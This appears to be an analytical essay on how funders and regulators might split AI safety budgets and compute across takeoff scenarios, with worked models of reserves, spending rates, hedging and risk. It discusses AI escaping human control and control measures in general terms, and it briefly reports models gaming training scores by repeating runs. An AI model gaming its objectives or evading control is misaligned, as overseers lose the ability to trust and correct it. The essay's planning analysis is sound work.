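Rideout seems best suited to physical scale-up, because governments can watch a rival's data centres grow and have time to build countermeasures. Under gradual diffusion, it would help in much the same way as ordinary defence spending. A software feedback loop gives the most reason to fear a sudden lead, but it might leave too little time to counter weapons nobody has seen before. Preparing in advance could still discourage a panicked attack in the first weeks. Rideout does much less to reduce the danger that a country's own AI escapes its control.

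Rideout could also conflict with other safety plans. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "mutually assured compute destruction", which depends on each side's chips being vulnerable to the others. Making data centres harder to attack might undermine such a deal. Work that is useful under one mechanism can therefore do harm under another, or under a different strategy for the same mechanism. The test from the running example can count this harm as a negative fraction. For example, fractions of 0.4, 0.7 and −0.2 add up to 0.9, which is not enough.

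### Preparing for fast change without a software loop

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that society should prepare for very rapid technological change even if no software feedback loop occurs. It considers a conservative case in which AI has just matched the world's human researchers in total research effort, the largest training runs have stopped growing, and there is no software feedback loop.

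They assume that over the next ten years, better algorithms make AI 10,000 times as efficient, and that the compute available to run it grows 1,000-fold. Total AI research effort would then grow 10-million-fold, or about fivefold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year. To convert effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard growth model:

Growth rate of technology = αS^λ / A^β

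Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. λ is 0.75, to allow for duplicated work, and β is 2.4, to allow for ideas getting harder to find. In this model, a century of progress in a decade requires roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort. The conservative case produces more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

This result is less secure than its margin makes it seem. Thinking is the only input to research in the model, but new drugs and machines also need laboratories, materials and physical trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this and still expect at least a century of progress in a decade. If AI labour could replace equipment in science only as easily as labour does in American manufacturing, the ceiling of about six times would apply here too. About 60 years of progress in a decade would still test institutions severely. The conservative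 case also assumes that AI can do nearly all the thinking in research, which people who expect gradual diffusion may not accept.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list six kinds of preparation:

- Prevent a small group from gaining extreme power, for instance by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.
- Help responsible and competent people reach the positions that will matter most.
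- Build AI tools that improve forecasting, negotiation and public decisions.
- Remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI.
- Design institutions for new questions, such as the rights of digital beings and property in space.
- Help more people understand what an intelligence explosion might involve.

Building tools for public decisions looks like the best general-purpose work on this list. Officials could use them to manage a software loop, negotiate an agreement on chips or regulate hospitals, although people must learn to trust them before an emergency. Spreading data centres around the world would help mainly under physical scale-up, and less if one company's algorithms gave it the lead. It might also make a treaty harder to verify. Property rights in space would matter little for decades under gradual diffusion.

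Some of these problems could wait until capable AI can help solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare working on them now to searching for drugs by hand, which has little lasting value if AI will soon do it much better. They favour acting now when a problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it, or when the opportunity to act will close. For example, people might use AI to seize a country before a more capable AI could stop them, and governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons. A general-purpose project that passes the threshold may still be worth postponing if neither condition applies.

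### Measures that both camps accept

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for goals that people with opposing AI strategies share. They propose that to benefit from AI, people must keep meaningful agency while living alongside it, and relations between rival powers must be stable enough to make that possible. Few people would object to either goal, but both are too broad for a funder to use in choosing grants.

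People who disagree strongly about takeoff have produced a more specific list. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project joined Narayanan and Kapoor to list what they agree on. They all support alignment research and want ways to control AI that work even if alignment fails. They want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

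Both camps can support the same measure for different reasons. The table gives a rough assessment of how the main candidate measures would help under each mechanism.

| Work | Software feedback loop | Physical scale-up | Gradual diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Some help early on, probably little against superintelligence | Useful, with time to prepare | Very useful |
| AGI Rideout | May discourage a panicked attack | Very useful if states compete | Some use as ordinary defence |
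| AI tools for public decisions | Very useful if people already trust them | Useful | Useful |
| Audits and whistleblower protection | Very useful, since most signs appear inside the company | Useful, though construction is visible anyway | Useful for learning from accidents |
| Alignment research and monitoring | Very useful if the methods still work on superhuman AI | Useful, with more time to test methods | Useful for making products reliable |
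| Government expertise | Useful only if officials can act quickly | Very useful for verifying agreements | Very useful for regulation |

Audits and whistleblower protection seem especially promising because they do not depend on outsiders being able to see a fast loop. They could also help identify which mechanism is operating. In the running example, much alignment research already counts as laboratory work, so part of the laboratory budget may pay for work that helps whichever mechanism holds.

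The two camps may continue to agree about measures even if their forecasts diverge. In 2025, both thought AI that could do virtually everything as well as top humans would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought it might well arrive before 2028. The case for audits did not depend on the earlier dates. But Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action in the United States even on the measures both camps support.

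### The case against relying on common ground

Measures that everyone accepts may be weak where the danger is greatest. Each camp can veto any measure that seems too burdensome under its own forecast, including those the other camp considers essential. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that methods other than alignment can help control weaker AI, but expect those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that a self-improvement loop would end with AI capable enough to make the other camp's supposed limits irrelevant.

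The forecasters' own plan goes much further than the shared list. In *AI 2040*, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. If a loop is likely to start in 2027, better incident reports and a few more experts in government are a poor substitute for delay.

Kapoor and Narayanan also have reasons to reject stronger measures. They argue that effective nonproliferation would require governments to license models and restrict what researchers can publish, and that these powers would keep growing as AI advanced. They are more open to testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. So the camps might agree on somewhat stronger measures than those in the 2025 list, but probably not on a delay until 2040.

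Suppose that, in the running example, general-purpose work is useless under the software feedback loop but counts for 0.6 under each of the other mechanisms. The fractions add up to 1.2, which is more than 1, so the work is still worth funding. The best split is 65 units of laboratory work, 13 of compute and treaty work, and 22 of general-purpose work. The money for general-purpose work comes from adoption safeguards and from compute and treaty work, so laboratory work loses nothing. This suggests that the objection applies mainly to allocators who treat resilience as a replacement for preparing for the loop.

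Political attention is harder to divide than money. Legislators who pass a mild transparency law may feel they have dealt with AI and move on. Alternatively, the law could create the inspectors and technical knowledge that a stronger law would need. Funders of common-ground measures should prefer ones that make later action easier, such as building government expertise, over voluntary promises that nobody can enforce.

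### Splitting the budget between worldviews

An allocator can give each camp its own money instead of looking for work that both camps like. Open Philanthropy did this for a broader disagreement about how to compare helping people alive today, farm animals and future generations. It called the approach *worldview diversification*. It put substantial resources behind each view it found plausible, and aimed to spend each share on whatever would do the most good according to that view.

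One reason to split the budget across worldviews is that returns diminish within each one. Another is that a foundation with staff and experience in several fields can change direction more easily. A split also resembles a fair bargain that people with different worldviews might accept before knowing who would control the money.

In the running example, an allocator could treat each mechanism as a worldview and divide the budget by probability alone, giving them 50%, 30% and 20%. If the leverage weights are right, this does as much harm as a 6% cut to a well-divided budget. But it protects the allocator from extreme claims about leverage. If someone persuaded the allocator to raise the loop's weight from 3 to 300, maximizing expected value with logarithmic returns would put more than 99% of the budget into laboratory work, while shares based on probability would stay the same.

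This protection is easier to justify for moral disagreements, where people may have no common unit for comparing benefits. The mechanism of takeoff is a factual question, so the allocator can at least try to compare the value of success under each answer. Fixed shares make more sense if the estimates of leverage are little better than guesses.

Fixed annual shares can also leave both sides worse off than if they traded. Suppose advocates of laboratory work and advocates of treaty work each control 50 units of the budget this year and 50 next year. Each unit spent on laboratory work does 2 points of good this year and 1 next year, while each unit spent on treaty work does 1 this year and 2 next year. If each side spends its own share each year, each achieves 150 points. If laboratory work gets the whole budget this year and treaty work gets it next year, each achieves 200.

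Different beliefs about takeoff can make such trades easier. People who expect a software loop within a year put little value on money that arrives afterwards, so they should be willing to give up a lot of it for money now. People who expect slow physical scale-up can accept the deal because they think they will still be able to use the later money. A foundation can enforce these trades between its own teams more easily than separate donors can.

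Fixed shares can also lead to too little general-purpose work. Suppose two camps each spend their own money, and a unit of general-purpose work is worth 0.6 of a specialised unit under either camp's mechanism. Neither camp would buy general-purpose work alone. But if each pays for 10 units of it, both benefit from all 20, which are worth 12 specialised units to each camp instead of the 10 it could have bought separately. With two mechanisms, pooling helps whenever q is above one half, the same threshold as before. Worldview diversification therefore works better if the camps can pool some of their money.

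### A portfolio of research assumptions

AI safety researchers made a similar argument before most current forecasts existed. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that different teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knew how advanced AI would be designed. Much of the work might turn out to be useless, but this approach would raise the chance that at least some of it was right.

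One important assumption was how closely future AI would resemble current systems. Researchers could learn a lot by experimenting on current systems if the resemblance was strong, but otherwise they needed more theory or new designs. Krakovna also distinguished between stating a safety goal directly and teaching it through human feedback, and between building AI as one system and as many separately trained parts.

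On this view, an unpopular research programme is worth funding if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose research was controversial. The essay recommended that funders keep bringing in researchers with different backgrounds, and mentioned the idea of filtering proposals for quality and then choosing among them by lottery.

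Such a portfolio spreads risk across specialised projects, so no single project has to be useful under every assumption. It can also improve the laboratory part of the running example's budget. Even if a software feedback loop is certain, researchers do not know whether it will produce systems like today's, so an allocator could reasonably fund both experiments on current models and methods that would still work after a major change in design.

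Developments since 2017 partly support both parts of such a portfolio. Krakovna predicted that if advanced AI used reinforcement learning, it would find cleverer ways to game its objectives. Epoch AI's 2026 experiment found a similar problem, with models repeating training runs until chance gave them better scores. But her 2017 essay does not mention language models, the basis of today's leading systems. A portfolio can cover only the assumptions people have thought of, so funders also need to leave room for researchers whose assumptions no one has listed yet.

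## Holding a reserve and acting on evidence

So far, the allocator in the running example has had to commit all 100 units before learning which mechanism is operating. A funder can instead hold some money back and spend it when better evidence is available. *Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

This gain varies by mechanism. Under physical scale-up or gradual diffusion, a funder should have years to notice and change course, but a software feedback loop may leave only months. It therefore makes sense to pay for laboratory work in advance and hold back the money meant for slower mechanisms. This argument is about the order of spending, so it would apply even if all the leverage weights were equal.

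### The reserve in the running example

Suppose the allocator spends 65 units on laboratory work now and holds the other 35 in a *reserve*. If physical scale-up occurs, the whole reserve goes to compute and treaty work. If gradual diffusion occurs, it all goes to adoption safeguards. With logarithmic returns, the expected value is

1.5 ln 65 + 0.6 ln 35 + 0.2 ln 35 ≈ 9.11.

Splitting the whole budget in advance into 65, 26 and 9 units is worth about 8.66, which is 0.45 less than holding a reserve. Multiplying the budget by m adds 2.3 ln m to the value of a split, so holding a reserve is worth as much as a budget about 22% larger. Laboratory work gets 65 units either way, so the gain comes from not having to divide the other 35 between two mechanisms when only one will occur.

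The calculation relies on three assumptions, none of them quite true: that the signal is clear, that the reserve is useless in a software feedback loop, and that work on the slower mechanisms can wait.

An unreliable signal removes most of the gain. If the allocator knows that takeoff is slow but the evidence identifies the right slow mechanism only 80% of the time, the gain falls from 22% to 5%, even with the best response, which is to divide the reserve according to the updated probabilities. At 90% accuracy, the gain is 10%. Putting the whole reserve into the mechanism indicated by a signal that is 80% accurate would do worse than splitting everything in advance.

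### Whether money is useless in a fast takeoff

If the reserve is still somewhat useful in a software feedback loop, the allocator should hold more of the budget back. Suppose a unit spent on laboratory work after the loop starts does half as much good as a unit spent beforehand. The best plan is then to spend 30 units now and hold 70, which is worth as much as a 55% larger budget.

William MacAskill and Tom Davidson go further in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about early-stage research. They argue for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, because a donor who invests until then could plausibly multiply the money by 10 to 100 and could also hire AI workers. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

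In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Manifund staff reply to a draft by MacAskill that, they report, suggests a large donor might give about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. They recommend 30% to 50%, partly because other donors' money is also invested in AI. In their example, a donor's $1 billion is half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until it has grown to $10 billion, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, so the donor's share falls from 50% to about 1%.

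This argument is good if returns are logarithmic, but weaker if much of the new money goes to other causes. Another objection in the reply is that letting AI spend hundreds of billions of dollars on alignment could amount to handing over control. Zvi Mowshowitz rejects saving altogether because he expects that by then people will either have lost already or be winning, with plenty of funding.

MacAskill's own main worry is that good philanthropy may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time, which extra AI labour cannot speed up. That would be an even bigger problem for a reserve meant for treaties and institutions.

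### Work that cannot wait

The weakest assumption is that work on the slower mechanisms can start after the signal arrives. To verify a treaty on chips, governments need trained inspectors, tested equipment and an agency that rival states trust. Much of this has to happen in sequence, so if it takes six years and physical scale-up leaves only four, doubling the money may not help.

*We need unhobbled donors* points out that organisations also often need years to earn the trust of policymakers, the media and AI companies, and that donors therefore lose less by giving too early than too late. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* lists other slow investments, such as reaching out to students, supporting early-career politicians, and building up AI safety research in China.

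The table shows what happens in the running example if a late unit of work on either slow mechanism is worth only a fraction of an early one.

| Value of a late unit | Laboratory work now | Treaty work now | Adoption safeguards now | Reserve | Equivalent budget increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 65 | 6 | 0 | 29 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 65 | 13 | 0 | 22 | 4% |
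| 0.5 or less | 65 | 26 | 9 | 0 | None |

A reserve is similar to general-purpose work that covers only the two slow mechanisms, so it passes the same test if the two fractions add up to more than 1. Treaty work probably loses more value through delay than adoption safeguards do. If late treaty work is worth 0.3 times as much as early treaty work, and late adoption safeguards are worth 0.9 times as much as early ones, the allocator should put 22 units into treaty work now and hold only 12 in reserve. This gains only 2% over splitting everything in advance.

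Early spending can also make the reserve more useful. Suppose 3 units spent now on training inspectors and setting up small organisations would raise the value of late work from 0.5 to 0.9. Even after paying for this, the allocator gains as much as it would from a 14% larger budget. MacAskill thinks spending that lets donors give more, and more effectively, later will often look best. Manifund's staff partly agree, but add that ordinary grants do much the same thing, because they start organisations and give grantmakers practice.

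Staff time is harder to hold in reserve than money, because an organisation can't save this year's working hours for 2029. It can come close by hiring people who can move between kinds of work and giving them useful work until it needs them elsewhere.

### What it would be worth to know the mechanism

If the allocator knew the mechanism before spending anything, it could put all 100 units into the matching work. The expected value would be 2.3 ln 100, or 10.59, compared with 8.66 for the best split made in ignorance. Achieving the same gain without knowing the mechanism would require multiplying the budget by e^(1.94/2.3), or about 2.3. The allocator should therefore be willing to give up to 57 of the 100 units to learn the mechanism, because the remaining 43 would then do as much good as the original 100 split in ignorance.

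No real study could give such a complete answer. If it were always right, a test that showed only whether the software loop would set the pace would be worth as much as a 91% increase in the budget. At 80% accuracy it would be worth a 19% increase, and at 60% only 2%. So several weak studies that share the same flaw may be worth very little, while one fairly reliable experiment could justify a large grant. For a foundation that gives $1 billion a year, the 80% test would be worth up to about $160 million if the answer came before the foundation committed its money.

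These values also hold only if the allocator would act on the answer. A foundation whose staff and grantees can do only laboratory work gains nothing from learning that physical scale-up is coming.

### Experiments that could tell the mechanisms apart

Epoch AI has argued that experiments would now do more than further modelling of existing data to settle the debate about the software loop. The data are so limited that one estimate of the returns to research effort is just below 1 but falls by two thirds if compute for experiments stays fixed.

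The table lists the main proposals. The last row comes from a critic who would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks.

| Experiment | Result that favours the software loop | Result that favours another mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Give similar researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute | Teams with little compute discover nearly as much | Discoveries rise and fall with compute, which favours physical scale-up |
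| Test new algorithms in small training runs, then in much larger ones | Gains found in small runs carry over | The largest gains appear only in large runs, which favours physical scale-up |
| Change the training data and the algorithm separately | Most gains come from algorithms, or from data that AI can produce | Gains need data from experts or real-world trials, which favours gradual diffusion |
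| Measure how well AI learns from few examples and keeps learning on the job | Steady improvement without new kinds of data | Little improvement despite higher benchmark scores, which favours gradual diffusion |

Gundlach and colleagues have run a small version of the scaling experiment, and Patel and Han have done the same for data. A full-size version needs as much compute as a leading model, so only a few companies could run it, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results secret.

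Randomising how much compute teams get would help detect severe compute bottlenecks but not mild ones. In the production function with equal weights, a team that loses 90% of its compute should work at 32% of its former speed if the elasticity σ is 1, 28% if σ is 0.83, and 18% if σ is 0.5. An experiment with a few dozen teams might distinguish 32% from 18%, but probably not from 28%. That small difference matters a great deal later on, because the loop has a ceiling if σ is 0.83 but not if it is 1.

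The experiments would also study human researchers, or today's AI, under conditions quite unlike a takeoff. Human teams with little compute might need years to find ways of working that need less of it, while millions of AI researchers might find them in a week. A result against the loop should therefore lower the loop's probability, but not to near zero.

### Signals and the switches they should trigger

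A funder that waits for evidence needs to decide beforehand which results it will act on. Otherwise, staff can explain away each new result or use it to argue for whatever they already wanted to fund. The table gives one possible set of rules for the running example.

| Signal | What it suggests | What the allocator does |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities improve faster for two quarters in a row, while research compute grows no faster than before | Software feedback loop | Releases the reserve to laboratory work and security within weeks |
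| AI leads most of a company's research, but progress speeds up only when new chips arrive | Physical scale-up | Moves most of the reserve to chip tracking and treaty work |
| Orders for chipmaking equipment and power plants rise sharply, and AI does more of the design and construction | Physical scale-up, perhaps about to speed up | Spends the rest of the treaty money early |
| Test scores rise for two years, while hospitals and firms change little and AI companies' revenue growth slows | Gradual diffusion | Moves the reserve to adoption safeguards |
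| Companies stop publishing measurements, or keep their best models for internal use | Unclear, but consistent with a loop | Keeps the reserve and pays for outside audits |

The first row's condition about compute matters because extra compute can also speed up progress, as Tadepalli argues it did at Anthropic. Unless the company also reports how much compute its researchers used, the same measurement could support either of the first two switches.

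Good signals may arrive too late. Suppose a loop takes six months to go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. If a company reports its progress every three months, outsiders will wait six weeks on average for the next report. Publication might take another month and an ordinary grant three more, which leaves about two weeks for the funded work. A foundation can shorten the delay by choosing recipients and signing agreements in advance, so money moves as soon as the signal appears. It could also release part of the reserve on weaker evidence and accept some false alarms.

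Companies may never disclose other signals. Anthropic publishes its measurements voluntarily, and a company in the middle of a loop would have strong reasons to hide it from competitors and foreign governments. Outsiders could then mistake secrecy for slow progress.

For example, suppose outsiders have a 60% chance of noticing a real loop in time and never see a false alarm. If they see nothing, the probability of the loop falls from 0.5 to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Because laboratory work has a high leverage weight, it still deserves as large a share of the total as treaty work. The allocator should therefore release the reserve when there is positive evidence of a slower mechanism, such as progress that closely follows the arrival of new chips, and not just because a year passes without signs of a loop. Audits and whistleblower protection also become more valuable, because they raise the 60%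 chance of noticing a loop in time.

### How quickly to spend

The reserve calculation has only two dates, before the signal and after it. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how much of its capital a funder should spend each year when the arrival date of AGI is uncertain. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk, which they put at $4 billion, and spends it on research and on influence over AI developers. With their central inputs, money M and the stock of research R change as follows:

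M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

Here r is the growth rate of unspent money, and x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence. The exponent of 0.3 means doubling research spending produces only 23% more research a year. Each year, 3% of the existing stock of research becomes obsolete. Influence follows a similar equation, but it loses half its value in less than three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

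Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success, Q, follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. The funder then maximises

∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−0.02t) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t. The last factor is a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless. The table gives the approximate share of capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

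| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

At the time, funders were spending at most about 3% a year. Cook later drew almost all the inputs from wide ranges instead of using single guesses. With those ranges, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results came from few samples, but they suggest that the high rates in the table depend on being fairly confident about the inputs.

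The model can also include a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns that AGI is close. The result improved by 36% when the funder could spend 10% of the money in the last six months, and by 56% when it could spend 20% in the last year. Surprisingly, the alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand. One likely reason is that Cook and Corlouer assume last-minute work is more productive when it can build on more earlier research. They expect money alone to achieve little at that stage, so doubling last-minute research spending increases its output by only about 4%.

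Philip Trammell criticised the model for treating all funders as one. If several donors, governments and companies react to each other's spending, the problem becomes a game, and the best rate for one of them may be quite different. He also found errors that he thought made the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after the alarm depended on whether the model counted money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results leave out such spending. This particular error therefore doesn't affect the table, but the figures of 36% and 56% deserve less trust.

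Another commenter suspected that spending so much more could do harm, perhaps by giving the field a reputation for extravagance. The model assumes there is always another project to fund, only slightly worse than the last. It has around 40 adjustable inputs, some of which Cook estimated after about five minutes' thought. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it handles other people's research poorly.

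Many forecasters now expect AGI by about 2030, so the first column seems the most relevant today. But donors have much more money than in 2022, and in this model a richer funder spends a larger share each year. The alarm also indicates only when AGI will arrive, not the mechanism of takeoff, so a funder cannot use the model to divide money between treaties and laboratory work.

Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should invest, built a simpler model to test whether short timelines make spending more urgent. Once a decade, a donor decides how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. The donor doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% if AGI has not arrived.

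Both models support spending faster when AGI is near, but Dickens's rates are far lower. One important reason is that his donor can still do good with any money left after AGI arrives safely. In an earlier version of his model, leftover money was worthless, and the donor spent much more each decade. Cook and Corlouer's funder also cares only about whether AGI goes well. How quickly to spend therefore depends partly on whether money will still matter after AGI, which is close to what MacAskill and his critics disagree about.

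### Investing the reserve in AI companies

Until a funder spends its reserve, it can invest the money in assets that gain value when the problem gets worse, a strategy called *mission hedging*. If fast AI progress makes safety work more urgent, shares in AI companies might provide more money just when the funder needs it.

Dickens argued in 2022 that AI safety donors probably should not buy AI shares as a hedge against rapid AI progress. He compared a basket of AI shares with a broad portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The comparison depends on how much more valuable money becomes when AI advances quickly, how unpredictable AI progress is, and how closely the shares follow it.

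The last of these was the main problem. Across American industries, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was only about 0.2. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, barely higher than the 0.15 for large American companies in general. Dickens estimated that AI progress varied by 4% to 20% a year. At 10%, the hedge needed a correlation of at least 0.5 to beat a global market portfolio, about the highest he thought achievable. At 20%, a correlation of 0.25 was enough.

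A narrow portfolio also grows more slowly than its average yearly return suggests, because the long-run growth rate is roughly the average return minus half the variance. If two portfolios both return an average of 6.1% a year, one with a standard deviation of 15% grows at about 5%, while one with a standard deviation of 30% grows at about 1.6%. Buying AI shares might also help the companies advance faster, which would partly defeat the purpose of the reserve.

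Dickens was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not add to such a hedge. He thought hedging made more sense for donors who cannot borrow to invest, and for those who expect a slow takeoff in which shares rise sharply early enough for them to spend the gains. His data are now old. Investors can buy shares in Anthropic, whose business is almost entirely AI, so they may be able to hedge much more closely than with a semiconductor fund.

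But the running example gives another reason for caution, because the reserve is meant for physical scale-up and gradual diffusion, while AI shares would probably do best in a software loop. Suppose a broad fund multiplies the reserve by 1.2 in every case. AI shares multiply it by 1.6 under the loop, 1.0 under physical scale-up and 0.5 under gradual diffusion, which also averages 1.2. If the reserve is useless under the loop, choosing AI shares does as much harm as a 12% budget cut. But if the allocator holds 70 units and late laboratory work is worth half as much as early work, the two investments are almost equally good.

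Many donors already have this hedge without choosing it. According to *AI stocks could crash*, the wealth of many AI safety donors moves with AI shares, though some hold the shares as a deliberate hedge. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the market value of the companies under scrutiny.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, valued at $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring. If a software loop began this winter, much of that money would be unavailable just when the hedge was meant to help.

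*Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026) advises donors with AI wealth to consider diversifying. Semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July 2026. A larger crash would cut most of the movement's funding at once, when each remaining dollar would be worth the most. A crash might also mean that AI was advancing more slowly, which would reduce the danger from a loop. But the allocator plans to spend the reserve when progress is slow, so at least the reserve should be held outside AI shares.

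## A worked case: dividing a laboratory's computing power

While a foundation can save money until it learns more about takeoff, an AI company cannot save computing time, because a chip left idle now does no extra work later. The company therefore has to keep dividing its compute while the mechanism is still unknown. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this choice in two 2026 papers, which contain the most detailed calculations so far of how to divide resources under a feedback-loop forecast.

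The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. *Pacing the frontier* means controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability. The proposal has four options:

- Pause work on frontier capabilities for a time and use all compute to serve customers.
- Set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research.
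- Make companies do their AI research with older models, for example ones from nine months earlier.
- Limit the risk each company may take, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors.

### How the model works

The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At "full speed", one company puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research, and uses 45% to serve customers. Takeoff then lasts 18 months. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

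F′ = φ(F) × √(xK).

Here K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. The feedback loop is in φ(F), the research productivity of AI with capability F. Gan assumes that φ rises tenfold over the takeoff. Because of the square root, halving the research share slows research by about 29%, and takeoff then lasts 22 months.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, given that it has not happened yet, is roughly

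[h(F) + k(F)F′] × e^(−S).

The first term, *state risk*, builds up every month the company operates a model of a given capability. The second, *step risk*, comes from each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. Slower progress adds months of state risk but leaves total step risk unchanged. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. A month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later risk.

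At full speed, these risks add up to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of that risk falls in the upper half of the capability range, which the company crosses in the last three months.

### Taking compute from customers

In the model, a regulator sets the division of compute, and the company follows it. The regulator may not reduce the value of the services customers receive during takeoff by more than 11.5%, or about two months' worth.

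If the regulator chooses one division for the whole takeoff, it can raise safety research from 5% to 14.8% of compute by taking the difference from customers. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51%, with the same loss to customers. In that case, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5% halfway through the capability range. Capability research keeps its 50% throughout, so new capabilities aren't delayed.

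Customers lose less when the company moves compute to safety research early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models then. The resulting knowledge also protects against nearly all the danger to come. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

The case for spending early holds only if the danger ends with takeoff, progress in safety depends on the share of compute it gets rather than the amount, and the productivity of safety research doesn't rise too quickly as AI improves. Gan calculates that this productivity would have to more than triple during takeoff before waiting could be better.

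### When capability research should pay

Taking the extra safety compute from capability research leaves customers' current service unchanged but delays better models. It also delays the end of takeoff, when the company no longer needs capability research and can use that compute for other things. If all of it can immediately go to serving customers, their share of compute rises from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot with each month of delay. If the chips are poorly suited to serving customers, their share stays at 45% and they lose much less.

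Slowing capability research has an advantage too, because it gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. In the main case, a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers. Weighing this against the lost services, Gan finds that the compute should come from capability research if customers can use less than 63.5% of compute after takeoff, and from customers if they can use more.

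The answer also changes if the regulator will accept a greater loss to customers. Each further unit of computing power taken from customers hurts them more than the last, and once the permitted loss exceeds about 30% of services, taking the next unit from capability research does less harm.

Capability research should also give up compute if it already uses more than 64% of the total, because losing a percentage point delays it less when its share is large. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its research share may be that high. At most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%.

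In the main scenario, if capability research starts with 11.5% of compute, allowing cuts to it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 51% to 50% at best. If it starts with 65%, the reduction can be 8.5 percentage points, so the dispute over whether to allow these cuts matters most for a company like Anthropic.

### Choosing a rule before knowing how well safety research works

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan also looks for a single division of compute that does reasonably well under 13 assumptions about safety research. In some, safety research is only a quarter or half as productive, or half of early knowledge becomes useless as AI improves. In others, danger continues after takeoff, or safety research also makes AI more capable, an effect called *capability spillover*.

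The regulator picks the division by minimax regret. Gan tests 11,804 constant divisions, in steps of half a percentage point. A division's regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the best division tested. If customers can use all the compute freed after takeoff, the result is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers.

This division has zero regret in all ten cases without spillover. When capability research keeps its 50%, the productivity of safety research does not affect how much customers lose. The regulator can therefore work out the largest acceptable safety share in advance, and that share is the best choice whether safety research turns out to be strong or weak.

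With spillover, the largest regret is 5.9 points. Spillover brings better models sooner, so customers lose less, and an informed regulator would have spent more on safety. Finding out whether spillover exists would remove this regret, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not change it. A funder could use this result when choosing what to study. It does not show the value of every measurement of productivity, because the calculation covers only perfect answers and constant divisions.

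A division can also have low regret and still leave a very high risk. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main scenario, the chosen division leaves a 97% chance of catastrophe, but its regret is low because no feasible division does better. None of the 13 cases removes the feedback loop, so the regulator in this exercise effectively knows the mechanism and doesn't have to weigh probabilities like the running example's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

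### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

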